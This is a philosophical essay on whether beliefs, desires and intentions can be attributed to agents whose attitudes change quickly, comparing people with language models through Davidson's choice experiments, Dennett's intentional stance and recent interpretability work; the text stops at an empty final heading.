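# Whether beliefs and intentions can be attributed to agents whose attitudes change rapidly

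## Beliefs, desires and intentions, and the ways they can change in people and machines

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short, because each has a proposition as its object, as when Galileo believes that the earth moves or Pia hopes that it will rain. To attribute an attitude is to claim that a given agent has it at a given time. Most attributions concern people, and most of the attitudes in question last for hours or years, so we don't have to ask whether they will last long enough to explain or predict what the person does. But a person in a heated argument can change position several times in a few minutes, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give opposite answers at the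 start and end of a conversation.

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay does not want to run into Sally, and he has just learned that she is going to tonight's party. Anyone who knows both facts will expect him to stay away. If he decides at lunchtime to spend the evening at home and is on his sofa at eight o'clock, we can explain this by his belief that Sally would be at the party, his desire not to meet her, and his intention to stay in. His belief is false if the world does not fit it, whereas his desire is unsatisfied until the world fits it. An intention is also unfulfilled until the world fits it, but it commits Jay to more than a desire does. He can want to see his friends and also want to avoid Sally, but he cannot sensibly intend both to go and to stay at home.

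### What an attribution does

An attribution can explain what an agent did, predict what the agent will do, or truly describe the state the agent is in. People seldom separate these functions because an attribution that serves one ordinarily serves the others too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), many philosophers who regard folk psychology as a kind of theory treat explanation and prediction as mirror images, since both require a picture of how the agent's states of mind fit together. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett goes further and counts something as explanatory only if it would have supported a prediction. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them happen to have a ward system of government. The generalisation that Joe hates cities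 with wards is true of every city he knows, but it explains none of his hatreds because it gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he comes across.

Whether it is true that Jay has the belief is a separate question. On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on folk psychology calls "heavy-duty", Jay's belief is something inside him that helped cause him to spend the evening at home. On a "light-duty" reading, talk of the belief is a practical device for predicting behaviour, and its success does not commit anyone to the existence of such a thing inside him. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version of the light-duty reading.

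The three jobs also require attitudes to last for different lengths of time. An explanation of Jay's evening requires that he had the belief and the desire when they led him to stay in. A prediction made at lunchtime requires that they last until eight o'clock, or at least produce an intention that does. A true statement about Jay's attitudes at lunchtime seems to require only that he has them then, though some philosophers would say that a state has to last to be a belief at all.

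### Why attitudes come in groups

A belief leads to a particular action only in combination with other attitudes. Jay's absence from a party does not reveal what he believes, because he might want to avoid Sally and think she will be there, long to see her and think she will not, or have the wrong date. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pressed this point in 1957 against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that a statement about someone's mind is equivalent to a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the objection with Gene, who believes it is going to rain but leaves home without a raincoat or umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain.

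Asking people what they believe does not solve the problem either. In *Mental Events*, Donald Davidson describes a man who is asked whether there is life on Mars and answers yes. His answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English, produced the sound on purpose and meant it as a reply, and each of these conditions is itself about his mind. Davidson concludes that there is "no assigning beliefs to a person one by one". He compares attitudes with lengths. We can assign a length to an object only if objects in general obey certain rules, for example that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Similarly, an observer can make sense of a belief only as part of a mostly consistent pattern of attitudes. A person can be somewhat confused, but if the confusion is too great, there is nothing definite for the person to be confused about.

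This makes change harder to detect, even in people. Suppose that Jay turns up at the party after all. He may have heard that Sally is ill, which changes a belief, or he may have made peace with her, which changes a desire. A friend may have talked him out of his plan without changing his belief or his desire. Or the observer may have misread him from the start. The observer cannot tell which of these happened from Jay's arrival alone, and needs further evidence about his other attitudes.

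Attitudes can also be inactive without being lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from standing ones, which are not. Someone who has wanted for months to propose to their partner still wants to while spending an afternoon on tax returns. Bennett makes a similar allowance for animals, whose responses to what they perceive come and go with alertness, sexual satiety and blood sugar. An animal that ignores a rabbit after a meal may still have the same beliefs about rabbits.

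### Weights, activations and context

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers that govern this computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the model applies the same weights again for each token, so a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes.

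The context is the text the model is processing: its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. It grows with every token the user or the model produces.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way from the context to the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the network update. It stores part of the result for later passes to use. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model has to continue the words "Michael Jordan plays". It combines the two names, retrieves an association with basketball from its weights, and carries that association forward to the position where it predicts the next word. Even in a model of modest size, Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token of a text uses 64,000 such links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Researchers who look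 for beliefs inside a model mostly examine its activations, often with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect properties such as whether the model treats a statement as true.

While a model's weights stay fixed, anything that changes in it must change through the context, the activations that depend on the context, or the random sampling of tokens, and this can happen within a single reply. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces one about a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? The text moves from a pencil to coffee beans to a candle, then settles on the coffee bean as the best fit. If each proposal expressed a belief, the model went through several beliefs in half a page, but if the proposals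 were only candidates, it may have had no belief about the answer until the end.

A long conversation can change how a language model represents information in its activations. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), information that a model represents as factual at the beginning can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, while general information unrelated to the conversation mostly keeps its status.

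Separate conversations with the same model start from separate contexts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model, a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context. Two instances share whatever training left in the weights, but nothing that either user typed, unless the developer has added a memory tool that carries notes from one conversation to another. Thousands of conversations can run at once, so two instances can disagree without anything having changed over time. Whether the disagreement is within one agent or between two depends on whether the attitudes belong to the model or to the instance.

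Further training changes a model's weights, and so the starting point of every later conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected material, can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge. They also found that implanted beliefs remain brittle if they contradict basic facts about the world. Developers often continue to fine-tune a model after release, so a product may keep its name while its weights change. Some products also switch models in the middle of a conversation, for instance from a standard model to a reasoning one, so the weights behind a conversation can change without any further training.

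### What can pass for rapid change

A model may answer the same question differently a minute later even if its attitude has not changed, because the software draws tokens at random and can give different outputs for identical inputs. To help distinguish this random variation from a change in attitude, an observer can ask the same question many times from the same point in a conversation, note how much the answers vary, and compare them with answers from a later point.

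Smolin and Wilder used a related method. They had a model reason several times about the same case, such as how likely it was that a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and asked it repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Answers varied even when they followed the same reasoning, but they varied more when the reasoning differed. In the two models tested, differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case. Smolin and Wilder conclude that a model's beliefs evolve as it deliberates. However, their design compares parallel branches of reasoning, not one branch with its own earlier state. It therefore provides good evidence that reasoning leads instances to different answers, but weaker evidence about what any one instance would have answered before reasoning.

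A model can also seem to change its mind when only the wording of its instructions has changed. Suppose that a model has to decide whether to send a patient for a kidney test. It may be told to do so if the probability of disease is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. Anyone who maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three cases. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before they acted when the instructions described a bet, while the strongest models showed little of this effect. (The researchers add that reluctance to bet might be ordinary aversion to risk.) If a user changed the wording and got a different answer, returning to the original wording would tend to bring back the original answer.

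A person can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time but reveal them one at a time. Jay may believe that the party is on Friday and also that it is on the 12th, without noticing that the 12th is a Saturday. If he is asked for the day and later for the date, he will seem to have changed his mind, though he has held both beliefs all along. Similarly, a model may give an event a probability of 60 per cent yet refuse a bet on it at two to one, which has an expected gain of 0.8 points for every point at risk. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some conflicts of this sort in weaker models arise because the model expresses a single underlying degree of belief on different scales when answering different kinds of question.

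They tested that idea by asking models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney screening, Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. When no such number fits a model's answers, the observer is close to Davidson's limit, with too little pattern for any belief to have changed. Attributing a belief does help predict the answers when a number fits, at least for one-off decisions of this kind. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs.

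What someone says can also change while their belief stays the same. An assertion expresses a belief only if the speaker is sincere, and Jay may tell his host that he would love to come just after telling a friend that he would hate to. With language models, the more common worry is role-play. A model told to answer as a medieval astronomer may say that the earth is at the centre of the universe, then drop the claim as soon as the role-play ends. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has come to realise that role. Only the second would be a candidate for changed belief. But an observer can call an answer insincere only by comparing it with a belief, so tests for lying such as the MASK benchmark assume that models have beliefs an evaluator can elicit.

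Even after an observer has ruled out chance, wording, contradiction and insincerity, an agent's attitudes may still seem to change faster than anyone can follow. Views differ on whether the observer can attribute beliefs and intentions to such an agent. One view is that a brief attitude is still an attitude, even if it is hard to detect. Another is that belief and intention require stability, so a state that disappears when the next question is asked was neither. A third is that the attitudes belong to something longer-lasting than the momentary state, such as a character or the system as a whole. Some would stop attributing attitudes to such agents and use other kinds of explanation instead.

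## Why fast change makes attitudes hard to attribute

When an agent's attitudes change rapidly, an attribution that was true when the observer made it may be out of date by the time the agent acts. A quicker or better informed observer can often overcome this problem. A second problem arises if the observer is free to suppose that the agent's attitudes changed whenever the behaviour does not fit. The attributions will then fit any behaviour and so explain none of it, and watching the agent for longer does not solve this.

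### Attributions that go out of date

The time between observing an attitude and the behaviour that the observer wants to predict is the lag. An invented example shows how it works together with the speed of change. Suppose that Jay keeps changing his mind about whether Sally will be at the party. His belief flips between yes and no at random, at an average rate of λ flips a minute, and a flip is equally likely at every moment, whatever he believes and however long he has believed it. An observer who knows what he believes now wants to know what he will believe after a lag of τ minutes. He will have the same belief if the number of flips in between is even (zero counts as even), and the chance of that is

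(1 + e^(−2λτ))/2.

If λ is 0.1, Jay changes his mind once every ten minutes on average. The observer's attribution then has about a 91 per cent chance of still being true after one minute, 57 per cent after ten minutes, and 50 per cent after half an hour, which is no better than guessing. A prediction can also come true partly by luck. The chance that Jay has not changed his mind at all in ten minutes is only 37 per cent, so in about a third of the cases where the ten-minute prediction is correct, he has dropped the belief and come back to it.

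The result depends only on λ multiplied by τ. A belief that flips once a second is as predictable over a tenth of a second as one that flips once a year is over five weeks. An observer who needs to be right nine times out of ten can tolerate a lag of about 11 per cent of the average time between flips.

Now suppose that the flips are not random. Jay believes whatever the latest message in a group chat suggests, and the observer reads the chat too. Jay changes his mind ten times a minute, a hundred times as often as before, but only one change in a thousand happens for a reason the observer cannot see. The observer can follow all the others, so only the unexplained changes cause errors. These happen at a rate of 0.01 a minute, so after ten minutes the observer will still be right about 91 per cent of the time. Fast change therefore makes Jay hard to predict only when unexplained changes are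 likely during the lag.

By reading the chat, the observer can follow Jay's beliefs as they change, but cannot tell at lunchtime what he will believe at eight o'clock. To predict that, the observer would have to forecast the messages. Otherwise, the observer can make only a conditional prediction, such as that Jay will stay at home if the last message is that Sally is coming.

An observer can also predict Jay's beliefs well without considering what he believes now. Suppose he alternates between believing that Sally will come and believing that she won't, and the first belief lasts nine minutes on average and the second one minute. Someone who always predicts that he believes she will come will be right 90 per cent of the time at any lag. These predictions succeed because Jay has a lasting tendency to believe that she will come, and attributing a present belief to him makes them hardly any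 more accurate once the lag is long.

Explanation is easier than prediction because the observer can look back. Suppose that Jay left for the party at 7.42, which nobody had foreseen, and that a recording has him telling a friend at 7.41 that Sally had cancelled. The lag is now one minute instead of several hours, and the observer can also use what Jay said afterwards. If a recording revealed his belief once a minute, with λ at 0.1 again, and two successive readings agreed, the chance that he had the same belief halfway between them would be over 99 per cent. Successive readings would disagree about one time in eleven, and his belief at the halfway point would then be anyone's guess. So an observer can often attribute attitudes reliably afterwards when prediction was hopeless. Such an explanation still meets Bennett's requirement that it would have supported a prediction, since anyone who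 heard Jay at 7.41 would have expected him to go. (Recorded activations could do the same job for a language model if researchers could read beliefs from them.)

The recording helps because it is evidence of Jay's belief that does not come from his departure. If an observer inferred the belief from his departure and then used it to explain why he left, the observer would learn nothing from the explanation.

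### Attributions that fit anything

Suppose a waiter offers Nadia tea or coffee, and she takes tea. When he offers coffee or cocoa, she takes coffee, and when he offers cocoa or tea, she takes cocoa. She repeats this cycle ten times, making thirty choices in all.

No fixed ranking of the drinks fits her choices. If she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, she also ranks tea above cocoa, so she should not have taken cocoa over tea. But if her preferences may change between choices, an observer can say that she preferred tea to coffee when she took tea, had come to prefer cocoa to tea when she took cocoa, and so on, however many choices she makes. Since a single ranking can fit any two successive choices but never three, the observer needs at least fifteen rankings, and so at least fourteen changes of preference, to account for thirty choices.

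Measured in binary digits, that explanation is longer than a list of the choices. The list needs thirty digits, one for each choice, while picking one of the six possible rankings fifteen times takes about thirty-nine. The explanation therefore fails Dennett's test for a real pattern, which is that describing the pattern must take less information than listing the data. Worse, it rules nothing out. Each pair of successive choices would have fitted some ranking whatever Nadia chose, so with fourteen changes the observer could have explained any of the more than one billion ways of making thirty choices. Only six of those ways fit a ranking that never changes, so a fixed ranking would tell us something about her.

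Lag is not the problem, because anyone who has watched Nadia go round the circle twice can predict her next choice. The observer might propose that her ranking changes by a rule. She starts with tea first, coffee second and cocoa third, and after every two choices the bottom drink moves to the top. This also fits all thirty choices, but it makes a prediction that could turn out false. By the fifth choice, the rule puts coffee at the top and tea at the bottom, so if the waiter broke the order and offered tea or coffee, Nadia should take coffee. If she were just following the circle, she would take tea as usual.

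### Davidson's experiments on choice

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls running into both difficulties in the laboratory in the 1950s. He wanted to use people's choices between bets to measure how much they valued certain outcomes and how likely they thought those outcomes were. But someone may choose a bet because she values the prize or because she expects to win it. Frank Ramsey had found a way to separate these in 1926. In Davidson's version, one option brings $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Someone who would rather have the money than the kick, but doesn't mind which option she gets, must think rain is as likely as not.

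Once the experimenter has found such an even-chance event, values follow. If a person is indifferent between an even chance of x or y and an even chance of w or z, then

u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z),

where u is the value that the person places on an outcome. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, gave a loss of four cents the value −1 and a gain of six cents the value +1, then looked for sums with the values −5, −3, 3 and 5. On this scale, suppose someone is indifferent between losing four cents for certain and an even chance of gaining six cents or losing some larger sum. The larger loss must have a value of −3, since −3 and 1 average −1. The experimenter can then use that sum to find the one worth −5.

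Each measurement relies on earlier ones, and therefore on the assumption that the person's values have not changed since. Davidson and colleagues tested only decisions made "over a brief period of time", and concluded that such measurement was possible for some individuals in suitable circumstances. They acknowledged in a later book that if preferences changed during a test, it would be hard to know how to test any claim about the structure of those preferences (Lee, 2010, *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*).

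With the economist Jacob Marschak, Davidson then tried a theory that does not require people to choose the same way every time. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) list several ways to treat someone whose choices conflict. An experimenter can call some of the choices mistakes, deny that the options were really the same on both occasions, or say that the person is indifferent. Davidson and Marschak warn that the last approach would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Nadia, for example, would be indifferent between all three drinks. Their own theory gives each pair of options a probability of choice and restricts how the probabilities fit together. If someone takes tea over coffee 60 per cent of the time and coffee over cocoa 70 per cent of the time, the weaker of two conditions requires them to take tea over cocoa at least half the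 time, and the stronger requires at least 70 per cent. The theory therefore allows some vacillation but rules out Nadia's choices, because she never takes tea over cocoa.

Davidson later called the results of this work "inscrutable". When people went back and forth between two options, he wondered whether they could not tell which they preferred or whether they changed their minds from time to time.

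Davidson began to suspect that the experiments themselves were changing people's preferences. He and Merrill Carlsmith had people make every possible choice between pairs from a small set of options, then offered the same choices again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any winnings until the end. Some people's choices were circular at first, but the circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. Merely making choices had altered later choices. To Davidson's surprise, though, when he pooled the sessions and assumed that people really preferred whichever option of a pair they had chosen more often, almost no inconsistencies were left. Apparently people had consistent values from the start and got better at choosing by them. He could not find a formal theory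 to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

The data allow an observer to say either that preferences changed until they settled down or that stable preferences gradually became clearer. In his 1976 essay "Hempel on Explaining Action", Davidson concludes that his earlier experiments had tested a static theory "when the assumption of stasis was evidently false". He also doubts that anyone has a clear idea of what would refute the theory. One of his examples comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that almost everyone preferred a sure $400 to an even chance of $1,000, but preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. No consistent set of values for the sums of money allows both preferences. But if winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had $400 for certain, the outcomes are not just sums of money, and the contradiction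 disappears. Nadia's preferences would also become consistent if we said that tea in place of coffee is a different thing from tea in place of cocoa. But an observer who may redescribe the options at will can account for any choice, and so explains little, as does an observer who may change the preferences at will.

Lee thinks Davidson drew too strong a conclusion when he later treated consistency as a condition of having preferences. She thinks his subjects' growing consistency supported the theory, at least over the longer term, and that he could have kept stability and consistency as simplifications, like the frictionless planes of physics, for researchers to correct as evidence came in. If she is right that the assumptions can be treated this way, a rapidly changing agent that does not fit them may still have preferences, and the observer needs a better model. But if they are conditions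 of having preferences, an agent that departs far enough from them has none.

The essay on Hempel also gives a reason why preferences that last for only one choice explain so little. Davidson writes that desires and beliefs, "however short lived, cannot be momentary", and that explaining an action by them implies a good deal about what else the agent would have done. In his example, Dora wants a ride on the fun wheel for a few moments. If she had believed during those moments that something she could do would get her a ride, then, other things being equal, she would have done it. The observer who gives Nadia a new preference to match each awkward choice cannot point to anything else she would have done.

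### Holding one thing fixed to find another

Davidson applied Ramsey's method to the philosophy of language. In his thought experiment of radical interpretation, an interpreter meets a speaker without knowing what he believes or what his words mean. She can tell when he holds a sentence true, but this depends on both meaning and belief, just as a choice between bets depends on both value and probability. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that the speaker mostly shares her beliefs, and then solves for meaning. If he holds "Gavagai" true exactly when a rabbit runs past, and she assumes that he has noticed the rabbits, she can conclude that the word has to do with rabbits. Once she understands enough of his sentences, she can begin to attribute mistakes and differences of opinion to him.

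The interpreter starts from beliefs that are among the most short-lived anyone has. The speaker believes for a few seconds that a rabbit is running past, and the interpreter's evidence is that this belief comes and goes with the rabbits. It is no harder to follow than Jay's belief when the observer can read the group chat. If the speaker agreed and disagreed with "Gavagai" regardless of what was in front of him, the interpreter could not tell whether his beliefs were changing, his meanings were changing, or he was not speaking a language at all.

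Even unlimited evidence would leave the interpreter with more than one acceptable interpretation. Davidson thought this was as harmless as being able to measure length in either feet or metres. Piers Rawling disagrees, because changing units leaves the same objects in the same order of length, while two interpretations may differ on which attitudes there are. For example, a hand movement may count as a signal, with beliefs and intentions behind it, on one interpretation and as a scratch on the other. Ellis questions the inference from what an interpreter could find out to what beliefs are. The inference holds if interpretivism is true, the view that to have an attitude is to be an agent whose behaviour is best interpreted by attributing that attitude. But Ellis argues that Davidson relies on a view of this kind without supporting it independently. Someone who rejects it can say that an agent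 whom nobody can interpret has beliefs that nobody can discover.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may want tea and choose well, want coffee and reliably do the opposite of what would get it, or have no preference and take tea regardless.

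The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because the simplest pairs of planner and reward function include absurd ones, such as a pair whose planner ignores the reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible pair also gives a pair of about the same complexity. They present this part of the argument as semi-formal because the complexity of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. They conclude that the observer needs an assumption about the agent's preferences or rationality that does not come from the behaviour.

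Their result covers Nadia because their framework lets behaviour depend on everything that has happened so far. An observer can say that her tastes keep changing, or that she has always liked tea best and cocoa least and makes a mistake at every third choice. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so it cannot by itself show whether her attitudes changed. But people often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share the kind of assumptions an observer needs. People can therefore still attribute attitudes in everyday life, but they rely on these assumptions as well as on behaviour.

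### Limits that give attributions content again

Economists have long had a rule against explaining behaviour by changes in taste. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a strict version in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and what people have learned or grown used to. If someone listens to more music every year, for example, they would say that past listening has made her better at appreciating it, so she gets more out of each hour. This research policy does not show that tastes never change. It is useful when the economist can measure the prices, the incomes or the hours of listening. An economist who could invent an unobserved gain in skill to explain each purchase would be no better off than the observer who attributed fourteen changes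 of preference to Nadia.

A less strict rule allows some change but limits how much. If an observer allows Nadia one change of ranking in thirty choices, at most 876 of the billion or so possible sequences will fit, and her actual choices refute the explanation by the fourth drink or soon after. For an agent that does change quickly, limiting the causes of change makes more sense. The observer can then allow any number of changes, provided each follows an event of a kind named in advance, such as a message that Sally has cancelled. The attribution can turn out wrong if the event happens and the behaviour stays the same, or if the behaviour changes without the event. If the observer doesn't know any causes, the conditions on probabilities that Davidson and Marschak tested still exclude some patterns of choice.

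It also helps to settle one of the unknowns by assumption, as Ramsey did. According to Lee, Davidson's early method would have counted someone who reversed a choice between two logically identical gambles as indifferent. Kahneman and Tversky instead assumed that people believed the probabilities they were given. They could then treat the reversal as a change of preference and look for its cause, which turned out to be whether the gamble was described in terms of gains or losses. Their assumption may be false of some people, but it allowed experiments to detect changes of preference.

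Finally, we can justify attributing a brief attitude if it explains several things at once. If Nadia offers to pay extra for cocoa during the minute when she supposedly prefers it, and grumbles when the waiter brings tea by mistake, the preference explains more than a single choice. With people, it is hard to gather much evidence of this kind before the attitude has gone, because each question takes time and, as Carlsmith and Davidson found, answering one can change the answer to the next. With a language model whose weights are fixed, a tester can avoid this problem by returning the model to exactly the same context before every question. Davidson did not think we could clearly say what should convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at one time, without a change of mind. If a model gave circular answers whenever a tester restarted it from the same point, even when the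 tester varied the wording and repeated each question enough times to rule out chance, a change of preference between questions could not explain them.

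## The view that a brief attitude is still an attitude

A woman who sees a ball flying at her face believes for perhaps half a second that it will hit her, and this belief explains why she ducks. The explanation still holds if she forgets about the ball straight away. Cases like this support the view that a state's duration does not affect whether it is an attitude. On this view, that depends on how the state fits with the agent's evidence, other attitudes and behaviour while it lasts. The agent still has a brief attitude, even though it is harder to detect and less useful for prediction.

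### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move. One method, the physical stance, is to apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle but take far too long. Another, the design stance, is to follow the program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks down. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The third, the intentional stance, is to assume that the machine will make the most rational move given its goals, the rules, and its information about the game. Dennett thinks it is a small step to call the information its beliefs and the goals its desires.

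A prediction of this kind depends on the information the computer has "at the time". That information changes with every move, so the opponent attributes new beliefs to the computer every few seconds and never has to ask how long the old ones lasted. We treat animals the same way. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and we expect it to go to the cheese. If the cat and the cheese changed places, we would at once attribute new beliefs to the mouse and expect it to turn round.

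Dennett sets conditions on believers, but they apply to an agent's beliefs in general. Most of what the agent believes must be true, and most of what it sincerely says it believes must be what it actually believes. If the world changes fast, the first condition favours beliefs that change equally fast. A mouse that went on believing for an hour that the cat was on the left would be a worse believer than one that kept looking. But the condition also limits how much an agent can vacillate. If an agent switched back and forth on every question while the facts stayed the same, and spent equal time on each answer, half its beliefs would be false at any moment. It could still meet the condition if it vacillated like this on only a few questions.

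Dennett (1971) claims only that we can predict and explain the behaviour of the computer and the mouse by attributing beliefs to them, which does not yet show that they really have beliefs. Interpretivists go further and hold that a system has attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) list three criteria for a good explanation: its predictions must be accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to derive. An explanation that attributes a brief belief can meet all three, because it can cover what the agent would do in many different circumstances at a single moment.

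Thermostats also seem to meet the interpretivist conditions for having attitudes. We could say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. Interpretivists can reply that a good explanation has to compare well with its rivals. The explanation that a switch closes below 20 degrees is just as simple, and it also lets us predict what will happen when the switch jams. Lederman and Mahowald use a similar argument against attributing beliefs to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. If we treat ELIZA as a lookup table, we can predict its mistakes as well as its successes. Requiring attitudes to last longer would not exclude thermostats anyway, since a thermostat in a well-insulated house can stay in the same state all night.

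### Agents who are not rational

Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the agent is rational, and people who keep changing their minds often seem irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), argues that the assumption is false of everyone. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. But an astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. This ordinary explanation in terms of belief makes no sense if the astronaut is perfectly rational.

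According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, we first look for something the agent didn't know or for a different goal, and only later question the agent's rationality. Stich disagrees. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. This matters for agents that seem to change quickly, because an observer who always protects the agent's rationality will keep inventing new beliefs and desires to explain behavior that can sometimes be explained by a mistake, without any change in attitudes.

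Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" is that when people reason badly enough, we have to stop describing them in terms of belief and move to the design stance. The "soft line" is to start from an ideally rational agent and add particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal. He thinks we attribute a belief to someone by comparing their state with one of our own, including the inferences we would draw from it.

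He illustrates this with two employees who fail to prevent an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that implied an explosion was likely, but no one proved the theorem needed to show this until six months later. We can easily say that Oscar believed the data but not the conclusion. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He claims that he remembered it, saw the light and was paying attention, but that evacuating never occurred to him. We can't imagine failing in that way ourselves, so we look for a hidden motive or doubt that he saw the light.

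Brief beliefs can be familiar in this sense. Most people know someone who agrees with whoever spoke last, and can easily say what that person believes after each speaker. It would be much harder to understand someone who switched every second, with nothing to prompt the change, between being certain that the front door was locked and being certain that it was open. On Stich's account, this would be because we could not recognise the person's reasoning, and the difficulty would remain even if each state lasted longer.

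Stich also denies that successful prediction is enough for belief. He quotes Dennett's admission that we would stop treating certain "people" as believers if we found that they were puppets controlled by Martians, even though their behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance. This is a serious problem for interpretivism, but brief attitudes could still be attitudes even if interpretivism is false. Stich thinks that beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour, and the half-second state that made the woman duck could be such a state.

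### Real patterns in changing attitudes

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett returned to the question of whether such attributions are true. He proposed that a pattern in data is real only if using it gives a shorter description than listing the data. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots that form a row of black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions in about half the space needed to list every dot. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves no space, and the pattern is no longer there.

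We can apply the test to Jay's changing belief about whether Sally will be at the party. Suppose an observer asks him once a minute and records 1,000 answers, which takes 1,000 binary digits. If his belief flips at random once every ten minutes on average, successive answers differ about 9 per cent of the time, and the observer can record just the changes in about 440 digits. If his belief flips a hundred times as often, the answers look like coin tosses and the saving disappears. The saving returns in full if the observer also asks a hundred times as often, so the faster pattern is just as real but takes more frequent readings to detect.

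A rule for the changes can save more. Suppose again that Jay follows the latest message in the group chat, but now with exceptions 2 per cent of the time. Anyone who already has the chat can reconstruct his 1,000 answers from the rule and a list of exceptions that takes about 140 digits. It makes no difference how often the messages reverse. (If the chat had to be part of the description, its length would count as well.)

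A belief affects more than one kind of behaviour, which answers the objection that the rule works just as well without belief because Jay might simply repeat the latest message. Suppose the observer records four things each minute: what Jay says, whether he has his coat on, whether he would pay for a taxi, and which way he would bet. The full record takes 4,000 digits. If all four depend on whether he believes that Sally is coming, the observer can instead record whether he has that belief each minute, in 1,000 digits, and add four short rules that connect it with the behaviour. This saves almost three quarters of the space, even if the belief changes as unpredictably as a coin toss. So a belief that lasts for one minute can pass Dennett's test if it explains enough during that minute. The preferences the observer invented for Nadia failed the test because each explained only a choice or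 two.

The saving by itself shows only that the four kinds of behaviour have something in common. This common element counts as a belief that Sally is coming because each behaviour makes sense for someone who believes she is coming and wants to avoid her. Dennett also accepts that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions. The test can therefore support attributing a brief belief without ruling out that another attribution would do equally well.

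### Rationality at a single moment

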